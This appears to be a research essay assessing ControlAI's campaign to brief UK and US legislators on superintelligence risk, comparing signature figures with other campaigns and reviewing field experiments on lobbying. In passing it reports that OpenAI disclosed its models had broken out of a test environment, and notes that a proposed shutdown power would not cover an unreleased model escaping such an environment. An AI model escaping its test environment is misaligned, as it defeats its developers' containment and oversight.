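Wasil described his work cautiously in 2023, telling staff that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. He mentioned loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers, but not as his main point, and he now thinks he should have emphasized them more. He also complains that the culture among AI policy people in Washington discouraged plain speaking, though he accepts that some of them would lose influence if they were fully direct.

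ControlAI put "extinction" in the first sentence of its statement. It showed the text to several MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign. García Martínez almost believed them, but decided that a handful of opinions was too little evidence to abandon a central message. She argues that a briefer who softens the message for one audience will eventually be caught giving another version to someone else, and that a legislator won over by a different argument is no use as an ally on extinction risk.

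The prediction was clearly wrong, as well over a hundred legislators have signed. But signing commits them to less than it seems to. The first sentence only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, so anyone can agree with it without holding a view on extinction. The signatories do declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, which many Labour MPs could support as their own party's policy. In their assessment of the campaign, lgonza and a co-author describe the signatories as recognising extinction risk, which is a generous reading.

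ControlAI was more open about the danger than about the remedy it wanted. It believes that nobody should build superintelligence, but its British statement asked only for regulation. García Martínez says that conversations moved on to a prohibition as members came to understand the problem. The campaign is some evidence that legislators will tolerate alarming language when the request is moderate, but it does not show that they would have signed a call for a ban at a first meeting in early 2025.

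The British results also don't show whether Wasil was wrong to be cautious. He was informing American staffers, who had no authority to endorse anything, whereas ControlAI was collecting signatures from British parliamentarians two years later. A proper test would randomly assign similar legislators to hear one version of the briefing or the other.

A vague warning can also strengthen the wish to outrun China, which is a separate reason to be specific. Wasil says Washington's standard response to dangerous new technology is to stay ahead, so that an adversary can't surprise it. That makes sense if the adversary is the danger, but it doesn't help if the builder can't control what it has built. In a later review of his trip, he says that most officials now accept AI as a security issue, and that advocates should explain why the standard response doesn't fit it.

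The advocate whose listener had nodded for 20 minutes met this problem when another staffer told him that the country simply needed to innovate as much as possible. In his experience, talking about arms races and weapons sometimes made staff less worried about catastrophe and more eager to outcompete China, so he steered conversations towards how hard it is to control AI.

Miotti answers for ControlAI that an American ban would have to come with agreements with other countries and measures to deter anyone who carried on. This answers the strategic objection only if China would agree or deterrence would work.

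No one has measured how often briefings make legislators more eager to race to build advanced AI. ControlAI's figures could not show this, because a legislator who left a meeting determined to beat China would be counted the same way as any other who did not sign.

### How many legislators signed, and how?

García Martínez reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. Andrea later put the share at about one in two. The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), and lgonza and their co-author give 125 for 5 May 2026. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" on 30 July. The table shows the pace between these dates.

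| Date | Legislators supporting the statement | Average added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23 (a third of 70) | 3 to 4, depending on the starting month |
| Early December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Unknown, but probably few |

The quick growth in the second half of 2025 fits García Martínez's description of support spreading from colleague to colleague. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster, but by then new signatures seem to have been arriving at about half the earlier pace. ControlAI may have already signed up the most sympathetic members. Its small team was also busy with debates and an amendment, so the slowdown isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

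lgonza and the co-author report a conversion rate of 48.5% and say that the 125 signatories came from more than 160 meetings. These can't both be right, because 48.5% of 160 is about 78, so about 47 signatures must have come some other way.

The real gap is probably wider. The 48.5% leaves out existing supporters and anyone who signed by email or just before a briefing started. The 160 meetings include one with the prime minister's office, and probably staff-only briefings and follow-ups. García Martínez had given 126 introductory briefings to parliamentarians in person by February 2026, and 48.5% of 126 is 61. On that basis, about half of the 125 signed without being persuaded in a meeting.

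The figures for the devolved legislatures suggest the same thing. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in those legislatures, but only about 31 of her 140 briefings (22%) were with their members. Either nearly everyone she briefed there signed, which would be extraordinary given the overall rate of one in two, or a good number signed without a briefing.

Emails from constituents explain only 5 to 10 of the missing signatures. Most of the other signers presumably signed because a colleague recommended it or because ControlAI wrote and asked. If so, the campaign can gain support without briefing every legislator, but there is less reason to think that a careful 45-minute explanation produces that support. Legislators who sign on a colleague's recommendation may also be unable to defend the position when a minister or a journalist challenges it.

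The improvement from one in three to one in two is also larger than it looks, because the second figure includes the first 70 briefings. If those produced 23 signatures and all 140 produced 68, the second 70 produced 45, nearly two in three. García Martínez had surely become better at briefing, but introductions from supporters also brought her people who were already sympathetic. Some members briefed in early 2025 may also have signed only months later, which would make the first rate too low and the second too high.

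The share is much smaller among everyone contacted. Andrea says ControlAI started with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. In its first year and a half, it persuaded 125 of them to sign, by any route. lgonza and the co-author put that at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but it is perhaps 7% of the combined total of 650 MPs, roughly 800 peers and nearly 280 members of the devolved legislatures.

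Some of the best-known supporters already knew the subject well. Among them, ControlAI features Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who told the Lords in February 2026 that he was a paid consultant on AI regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). Such people may well have supported binding regulation before, but their names still made it safer for less expert colleagues to sign.

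### How ControlAI compares with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective things a donor worried about extinction could do. They declare a conflict of interest, since some of ControlAI's staff founded their group, Torchbearer Community. They invited criticism and published their figures, so readers can check the calculations.

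The table uses their numbers for the campaigns that sought support from national legislators. The last column shows each campaign's yearly total divided by the number of staff who worked directly on Parliament.

| Campaign | Aim | Supporters and period | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
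| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the EU | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Environmental principles | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 9 | 2 to 3 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8 to 33 |
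| Results UK | International development | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1 to 2 |

The other two campaigns are harder to compare. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, during the war in Gaza. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters before the 2024 election.

ControlAI's lead in this table depends on several choices, including the start date. García Martínez began briefing in September 2024 and dates the systematic effort to November, while lgonza and the co-author count from December. Counting from September gives ControlAI 75 supporters a year over 20 months, a lower rate than the People's Pledge.

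The choice of which supporters to count matters more. All 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were MPs. ControlAI's 125 include about 46 MPs, a similar number of peers, and 32 members of devolved legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, less than half the pace of the People's Pledge and about the same as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years.

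lgonza and the co-author agree that Zero Hour is the closest match. It is a small organisation that asks members to back a specific position. It has more than 75,000 registered supporters who can press their own MPs, but only one or two people working on Parliament. If it has one, its yearly total per person is well above ControlAI's, and if it has two, clearly below. The figures therefore can't show that direct briefings outperform pressure from constituents. Most of Zero Hour's staff are volunteers, though, and its supporters do a lot of unpaid work that the calculation ignores.

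The People's Pledge had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Its director had sat on Labour's national executive, a wealthy Labour donor chaired it, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch. A poll taken before the campaign began found that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. These advantages make it less surprising that 87 MPs signed in a year. They also make it hard to know how much the campaign, rather than existing public demand, led to the referendum that followed.

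The table understates the Big Ask. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which lapses when the parliamentary session ends, so the signatures must have come within about 18 months of the launch in May 2005, a rate of around 275 a year. By the end of that period, the government had also put a climate bill in its legislative programme. At the same point in its own campaign, in mid-2026, ControlAI had more than 125 signatures and no government bill.

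lgonza and the co-author reply that ControlAI asked for more and started from less. It clearly did start from less, since few members had considered superintelligence. Whether it asked for more is doubtful, because supporting a statement that asks the government to keep a promise isn't obviously braver than supporting a motion for a new law.

They also say ControlAI had no existing public opinion to build on, but García Martínez brought to her meetings a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The public already supported regulation, even if it may not have been thinking about extinction.

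All eight campaigns were chosen partly because they were well known and relatively successful, so they are a demanding standard for judging how quickly a campaign gathers signatures. But the comparison leaves out campaigns that gathered names quickly and then achieved nothing, so it doesn't show how often early signatures lead to results. Support can also shrink, as it did for the Conservative Environment Network, which fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less exposed to one party's losses because its supporters come from different parties.

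The best-supported claim is that about three people, starting without contacts, persuaded some 90 members of the UK Parliament to sign a statement on a subject most had barely thought about. lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause, since legislators had spoken out about extinction risk on this scale only in Britain, where it was campaigning hardest. Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the AI Security Institute, so its legislators may have been unusually receptive. Still, few of them would probably have signed in 2025 if nobody had asked.

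### What happened after they signed

Two debates in the House of Lords came first. Lord Fairfax secured one on 8 January 2026, where he urged the government to protect humanity from superintelligence and feared that it might have only about five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath moved the second on 29 January and mentioned ControlAI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). He compared the moment with the work of the Warnock committee, which proposed limits on embryo research before scientists were able to reach them. The following month he made the case for an international pause to a specialist audience in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

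Ministers conceded little. They told the Lords on 26 January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could build it, and that the AI Security Institute was watching for new risks (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In February a minister said that the government would legislate where necessary. By July, when asked about AI legislation, the government pointed to a bill to make regulation support economic growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ControlAI was also competing with an industry that had far better access to ministers. Lord McNally, who sits on the Lords committee for communications and digital matters, said in June that his briefings seemed to come from two directions, the first being the technology sector (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

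In the Commons, Alex Sobel tabled his shutdown amendment on 18 March 2026, to a government bill on cyber security. It was new clause 12, or NC12, and ControlAI helped him to draft it. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister could have ordered a shutdown only in an emergency, which required three things:

- a compromise of an important network;
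- an AI system that caused it or contributed to it;
- a reasonable likelihood of catastrophic results, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order and practise using it. They could have asked the High Court to cancel an order.

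lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. That recognition takes up part of one item in the final subsection, which required a report every six months on possible causes of emergencies. Nothing in the clause would have stopped a company from building superintelligence.

The shutdown power was also limited to systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. On a plain reading, it would not have covered an unreleased model that escaped from a company's test environment.

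The Commons considered NC12 alongside other proposals on 16 June. The government had a comfortable majority that day. Members rejected a different new clause, on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. NC12 evidently did not get into the bill, because TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power in the Lords.

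ControlAI then wrote a whole bill. Before it reached the Commons, the group used its website to invite any parliamentarian to "table our bill", with an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry. In July Sobel had called for ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority. On 8 September he introduced the text as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

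The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources and inputs needed to build them, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban, according to Mondaq. ControlAI had kept this request out of its original statement.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. About 93 members at Westminster had supported the much milder statement in May, so perhaps three-quarters as many supported the stronger demand. The two groups may not be the same people, and between the statement and the letter OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The briefings don't deserve all the credit for the letter, but ControlAI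 already knew whom to ask and had a bill ready for them to support.

Burnham's office turned the bill down. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, and Mondaq expected it to go little further without government support. Such bills usually fail for lack of parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Big Ask overcame that obstacle when the government adopted its proposal. ControlAI would need the government to do the same for its bill, but it had spent most of its effort on members who cannot decide what the government adopts.

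ControlAI's part in these formal steps is easier to establish than its effect on opinions. It helped write NC12 and wrote the bill, so neither text would have existed in that form without it. This does not show that either text influenced ministers.

### The same method in other countries

According to Andrea, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026, with one staff member in Canada and one in Germany. The staff member in Canada had met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months by the time of lgonza's assessment. Andrea credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where ControlAI's own staff and several well-known researchers testified. A hearing puts the arguments on the public record and lets members question witnesses, but it doesn't commit them to act, and ControlAI helped supply the witnesses. The reports mention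 briefings in Germany but no endorsements or formal action there.

ControlAI has been slower to reach legislators themselves in the United States. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met people at more than 90 congressional offices, but only 18 members of Congress in person, about 3% of the total. ControlAI now reports more than 100 briefings of members and staff since the middle of 2025. It doesn't publish the share of briefed American legislators who endorse its campaign, and the British rate wouldn't apply to these briefings because they include staffers, who can't endorse a campaign on a member's behalf.

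Miotti says ControlAI has shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. It would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. The bills Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 go well beyond that. According to The Standard, the House version would also pause work on any AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power until a new federal department had written safety rules. ControlAI may have helped make the subject familiar in Congress, but the American legislators who acted first did not simply adopt its text. They also acted in the same month that an Anthropic employee's resignation put extinction risk in the news.

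## Do controlled experiments show that briefings change what legislators do?

Nobody appears to have run a field experiment on briefing legislators about superintelligence or extinction risk. Political scientists have run several on other subjects, mostly bills in American state legislatures on subjects such as veterans' benefits and student aid. One experiment was about AI, but it tested emails and measured clicks. In the study closest to what ControlAI does, face-to-face briefings by an advocate had no measurable effect on legislators' support, while the same information from a legislative staffer probably increased it slightly.

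A campaign's own records can't establish whether briefings change what legislators do, because they don't show how many legislators would have given their support anyway. They can also make a campaign look less effective than it is if it concentrates on sceptics. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that political donors who give to waverers can likewise seem to have no influence even when the money works, because waverers were less supportive to begin with. Choosing at random which legislators to brief removes both biases. Any later difference in support between the briefed and unbriefed groups then comes from the briefing or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

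Researchers still have to count legislators who decline the invitation as part of the invited group, because leaving them out would bring back the self-selection that the lottery removed. Comparing the full groups gives the average effect of being invited, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. If 40% of those invited attend, and the invitation alone has no effect on the rest, the average effect on those who attended is the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.4.

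### The experiment on AI

In late 2021 an American think tank emailed all of the country's roughly 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) randomly varied what the email contained. Some legislators received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral facts about AI. A control group received only a description of the think tank.

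Compared with the control group, the emails with facts raised engagement by 28% and the emails with stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for the webinar or attending it. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators in the control group had responded (an invented figure), about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the other emails. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, in both parties. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that legislators responded more if their state had not yet passed any law on AI.

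These results measure whether legislators paid attention, not whether they came to support any policy. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, and they were about competition and ethics, not loss of control. Still, the results suggest that legislators will open a message about AI from a stranger, as Wasil and García Martínez also found.

### The same facts from an advocate and from a staffer

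Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They began in a southeastern state, where the lower house was considering 16 bills to help veterans. An advocate and a staffer gave legislators the same information in one-to-one briefings in the legislators' offices. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and now interviewed its members on a public-access television show. The staffer worked for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus.

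A lottery assigned 24 of the 81 participating legislators to the advocate, 29 to the staffer, and 28 to no briefing. Each legislator in the first two groups was to be briefed on four of the 16 bills, also chosen at random, and nearly all the meetings took place. Camp and his co-authors then checked whether each legislator cosponsored each bill, which means publicly adding one's name to it. They counted one legislator's position on one bill as one observation, so the 1,084 control observations include those for the 12 bills that each briefed legislator did not hear about.

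Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% after the advocate's briefing and 26.7% after the staffer's. Most of the staffer's lead of more than ten points was due to chance. Two of the 16 bills were popular anyway, and the lottery happened to give the staffer a disproportionate share of the briefings on them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of legislators would cosponsor a popular bill and 5% an obscure one, whether or not anyone briefed them. If popular bills make up 30% of the staffer's briefings but 15% of the control group, the staffer's legislators will cosponsor 21.5% of the time and the others about 13%. The briefings would appear to raise cosponsorship by about eight points even though they had no effect. Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing legislators on the same bill, and the staffer's estimated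 effect fell to 4 points.

| What legislators received | Measure of support | Without it | With it | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate's briefing on veterans bills, 2016 | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points |
| Staffer's briefing on the same bills, 2016 | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 points |
| College lobbyist's report, by email, 2016 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points |
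| Same lobbyist's report, by email and post, 2017 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points |
| Trade association president's email, 2018 | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

On its own, the adjusted figure for the staffer is weak evidence. Its standard error is 3.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The advocate's result is a little more precise and makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely. Because the two ranges overlap, the experiment is better evidence that the advocate achieved little than that staffers are more effective than advocates.

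The experiment by Camp and colleagues also compared one advocate with one staffer, and the staffer was apparently a researcher on the project. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes giving briefings as the caucus's intern in an earlier experiment, and Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part in theirs. He may have been better at briefing legislators than the advocate was. He also knew which legislators he needed to persuade and on which bills, though he could not have misreported the result unnoticed, because cosponsorship is a public record.

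### Reports that nobody tweeted about

The other three experiments tested written messages about higher education funding in a north-eastern legislature with well-paid, full-time members. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet in support of two budget items, and a randomly chosen group also received a one-page research report. These two experiments therefore measured only the effect of adding the report to the request, and they found no visible effect.

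The percentages are based on very few tweets. In 2016 the lobbyist got about six tweets without the report and three with it. Camp and colleagues had enough legislators to detect a gain of 12 points, but not a rise from 3% to 5%. Legislators who received the report in both years tweeted slightly less than those who never received it, a difference of one tweet.

In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed half of the legislators and not the others. No legislator in either group tweeted. Dozens of colleges had been lobbying on the same issue that season, so one more email may have made no difference. Some offices had read the earlier messages, because staff replied to them, often with a form letter about the importance of education.

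### What a trusted briefer can do

Zelizer's earlier experiment, in the same southern state the year before, is better evidence that a staffer's briefings can change what legislators do. He offered briefings to 76 legislators, each on four of 16 veterans bills, and saw 74 of them in person. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The gap stayed at about five percentage points after adjustment for differences between bills and legislators.

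Zelizer told legislators that the caucus endorsed none of the bills, and his reports covered costs as well as benefits. One bill contained a serious drafting error, which he pointed out in the briefings. The sponsor later fixed the error, but the legislators Zelizer had briefed were still 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. He warns against making much of a single bill chosen afterwards, but the result suggests that he was informing legislators and not just reminding them that the bills existed.

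The briefings mainly influenced legislators who often supported the sponsor's other bills, and had little or no effect on those who seldom did. So a briefing can widen the gap between likely supporters and likely opponents even when the briefer is neutral.

Support also spread between colleagues. Many legislators in this state shared an office suite, so Zelizer combined the two years of veterans bills to measure how briefing one legislator affected their officemates. A briefing alone raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points, a briefed officemate alone by 3.5, and both together by 11.8. The officemate effect appeared only for bills that reached a vote of the whole chamber, presumably because that is when legislators need advice on how to vote. ControlAI's staff describe similar spread among British parliamentarians, and the experiment makes their account more believable. In a separate study, Zelizer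 had a caucus of new members discuss randomly chosen bills. Support for those bills rose, most of all among members of the party opposed to the sponsor's.

Theories of lobbying suggest that the source should matter, because a legislator who can't check a claim has to consider the speaker's motives and will discount advice from somebody whose aims are far from their own. ControlAI openly wants a ban, so it is in the advocate's position. In Britain, the House of Commons Library is closer to the staffer's position, and fellows whom outside funders place in government offices are somewhere in between.

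### Constituents and restaurant tables

Legislators seem to respond more to their own voters than to interest groups. In a field experiment by Yan (2020), summarised by Camp and colleagues, a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. *Call Your Legislator* reports a similar experiment in Michigan, in which legislators were chosen at random to hear from constituents about a bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) puts the effect at 11–12% for legislators who received at least one call, regardless of their party or how safe their seat was.

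Information about voters' opinions can change how legislators vote, even without any calls. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts, and those members were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Such information could hurt a campaign as easily as help it. A legislator who learned that voters wanted AI slowed but not stopped might become less willing to support a ban.

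Where a meeting takes place may also matter. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), an experiment by Christian Grose and three colleagues, a lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. It asked one group for meetings in their Capitol offices, asked another for meetings in a restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and to say so on social media.

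*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' public summary in Good Authority, reports that support for the policy was more than 25 percentage points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the others. Office meetings seem to have achieved little. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40 members, and 25 points is about ten people.

Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing a 12-point effect, and neither account explains the difference. The lower figure may be the average effect of lobbying across both settings, since a gain of about 25 points in restaurants and about zero in offices averages 12 or 13. Or it may be the effect on everyone the firm invited, with 25 the effect on those who came. That would mean only about half accepted, but Good Authority describes the acceptance rate as quite high.

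Grose and his colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed and less often interrupted outside the office, but the design can't separate those reasons from others, such as a longer conversation. Like Zelizer's briefings, the restaurant meetings had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the lobbyist's. If the result holds elsewhere, advocates would do better to meet legislators in restaurants than in offices, at least when the legislators already partly agree with them.

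### Reaching someone who can act

A briefing can work only if someone agrees to the meeting. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives to meet local people about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but the group described them as donors in a randomly chosen third of the requests and as constituents in the rest.

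Kalla and Broockman found that 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (8 of 64) offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others (3 of 127). These counts are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The donors were no more likely to get a meeting of some kind (52% against 57%), but the people they met were more senior, even though the email never said that they had given to that particular politician.

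The experiment provides almost no evidence about effects on policy. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. For a campaign on AI risk, the results suggest that a donor's name would help most in getting a meeting with the member rather than an aide, which ControlAI has struggled to do in Washington.

Only one of these experiments measured whether a briefing led to a policy taking effect. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came.

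Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls. About 32% of municipalities in the control group were using reminders, and attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points. The average gain across all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, was about 4 points. The true effect on those who attended could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Finance officials reported much the same increase as mayors did, so the mayors probably weren't overstating their use of reminders just to be polite.

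In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the result of a real study. They then moved their estimates towards that result, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

Most of the mayors who attended the briefing did what they would have done anyway, even though this was close to the best case for a briefing. A mayor can send reminder letters without having to persuade a legislature. The letters are cheap, bring in money and draw hardly any objections, and the mayors heard about them from an association they trusted.

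### Would AI be different?

Legislators know little about advanced AI and few have taken a public position on it, so a briefing could change their minds more than one on student aid could. Schiff and Schiff's finding of greater interest in states without AI laws is consistent with this. But the briefings and restaurant meetings worked best on people who were already inclined to agree, and on a new issue campaigners, and even legislators themselves, may not know who those people are. Legislators may also adopt their party's position before a briefing can influence them. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators to find out whether AI policy, which had looked bipartisan, was becoming partisan.

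Zelizer's briefings also had almost no competition. Of 579 lobbyists registered in his state, none represented veterans, and no committee was responsible for their affairs. A British MP or an American congressman who hears about loss of control from ControlAI can expect to hear from technology companies in the same month, which might cancel out a small effect from one briefing.

The larger stakes of AI risk could make a briefing more or less effective. A legislator who accepts that AI might kill everyone has a far stronger reason to act than one who learns that a grant scheme is short of money. But the claim is also much harder to accept, and a busy legislator can't check it, so more depends on trusting the messenger. The advocate did badly on trust. ControlAI's habit of opening with a list of famous scientists is a sensible response to this problem, though none of these experiments tested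 whether citing respected people helps.

Tweets, cosponsorships and signatures on ControlAI's statement can fairly be compared, since all are weak outcomes that take so little effort. No experiment found anything near ControlAI's conversion rate of about one in two. But some of those legislators would probably have signed if they had only been asked. In the college experiments, everyone received the request, and adding an explanation made no difference.

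The experiments are least useful for judging lobbying over how laws are drafted. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely finished, and that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, over what goes on the agenda and into the text. ControlAI's amendment and bill belong to that earlier stage. *Informational Lobbying*, a review first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 85% confidence that this kind of lobbying can shift policy. That is compatible with four failures in a row, because a method that usually fails can still be worth using if it is cheap and the occasional success is large.

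### What a trial of AI briefings would need

A useful trial would separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the request. One group of legislators would receive a short email asking them to endorse a statement, a second would receive the same request at the end of a full briefing, and a third would receive nothing until the trial was over. The difference in outcomes between the first two groups would measure the effect of the briefing.

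A trial should give some legislators an equally good briefing on another AI topic, to separate the effect of the argument about extinction from the effect of a polite visitor's attention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts with a similar design. Participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. A trial with legislators could also randomly vary whether a campaigner or a parliamentary researcher gives the briefing.

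The study should measure more than signatures. Before the briefing and again some months later, interviewers with no connection to the campaign could ask legislators to explain the concern in their own words, say how likely they think it is, and say whether they would rather slow AI down or outrun China. Answers to the last question would show whether briefings lead legislators to support a race. The study could also track questions to ministers, amendments and votes, which are on the public record. The analysis would have to include every legislator in the lottery, whether or not they came to the briefing.

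Legislators talk to their colleagues, as the officemates in Zelizer's study did, so a member of the control group may sign because a briefed friend recommended it. The trial would then understate the effect of briefings. Assigning whole offices or groups of close colleagues to the same condition would reduce this problem but make the results less precise.

The other constraint is the number of MPs. Suppose researchers divided 600 MPs into two equal groups and 5% of the control group endorsed the statement. The trial would have a four in five chance of detecting an effect only if about 11% of the invited group endorsed it. If 40% of those invited attended, the briefing would have to raise endorsement among them by about 15 percentage points, three times the effect of Zelizer's briefings. Adding a third or fourth group would make an effect even harder to detect. A larger trial would be possible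 in the American state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members in total.

Another reason not to start at Westminster is that ControlAI has already written to everyone there. In a country where it is just beginning, a small team can't brief the whole legislature in its first year anyway. The team could invite members in random order with little disruption to the campaign, and those still waiting would serve as the control group.

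## What do closed-door group meetings and demonstrations achieve?

A group meeting can reach dozens of decision-makers in an hour, and its organisers usually keep the press out. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on such a meeting about advanced AI, or published a survey of participants' views before and after one. The closest measured result comes from the session for Brazilian mayors, which was about tax reminders. So the evidence comes from looking at what happened after particular meetings and checking whether the meetings caused it.

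### Why organisers close the doors

Meeting in private is meant to let people say what they would not say in public. A senator can ask what a neural network is without the risk that an opponent will use the question in a campaign advertisement. A chief executive can admit to a worry that would alarm investors, and competitors can talk to each other without appearing to make concessions.

Many organisers use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London foreign policy institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. An off-the-record agreement is stricter, as it also bars participants from publishing what was said. A classified briefing is much stricter than the Chatham House Rule, and disclosing its contents can be a crime.

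Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, thinks private meetings work. In a June 2026 committee press release, he praises a series of closed-door roundtables on AI and cybersecurity and says members of both parties took part enthusiastically. He hosted the roundtables, so he was likely to judge them favorably.

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that outsiders can't correct false claims they don't hear, and that closed hearings give technology executives time with senators that teachers, workers and civil rights advocates don't get. It adds that even the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which dealt with national security, held public hearings. The lack of a record also makes it hard for researchers to judge whether a meeting worked, because participants choose what to tell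 reporters.

Legislators don't always need privacy to be candid. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics, and the Associated Press quoted the exchanges. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards. The reporters don't seem to have inhibited either of them. A roundtable is less formal than a hearing, and that informality may encourage some of the frankness that people credit to privacy, though nobody knows what the members held back.

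The roundtable also covered deepfake pornography, chatbots handling government data, energy use, and whether a military AI might refuse to let soldiers kill. Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank ITIF, briefly answered Crane's question. He did not expect AI to kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. AP reported no decision or follow-up.

### Puerto Rico, Kissinger and Bletchley Park

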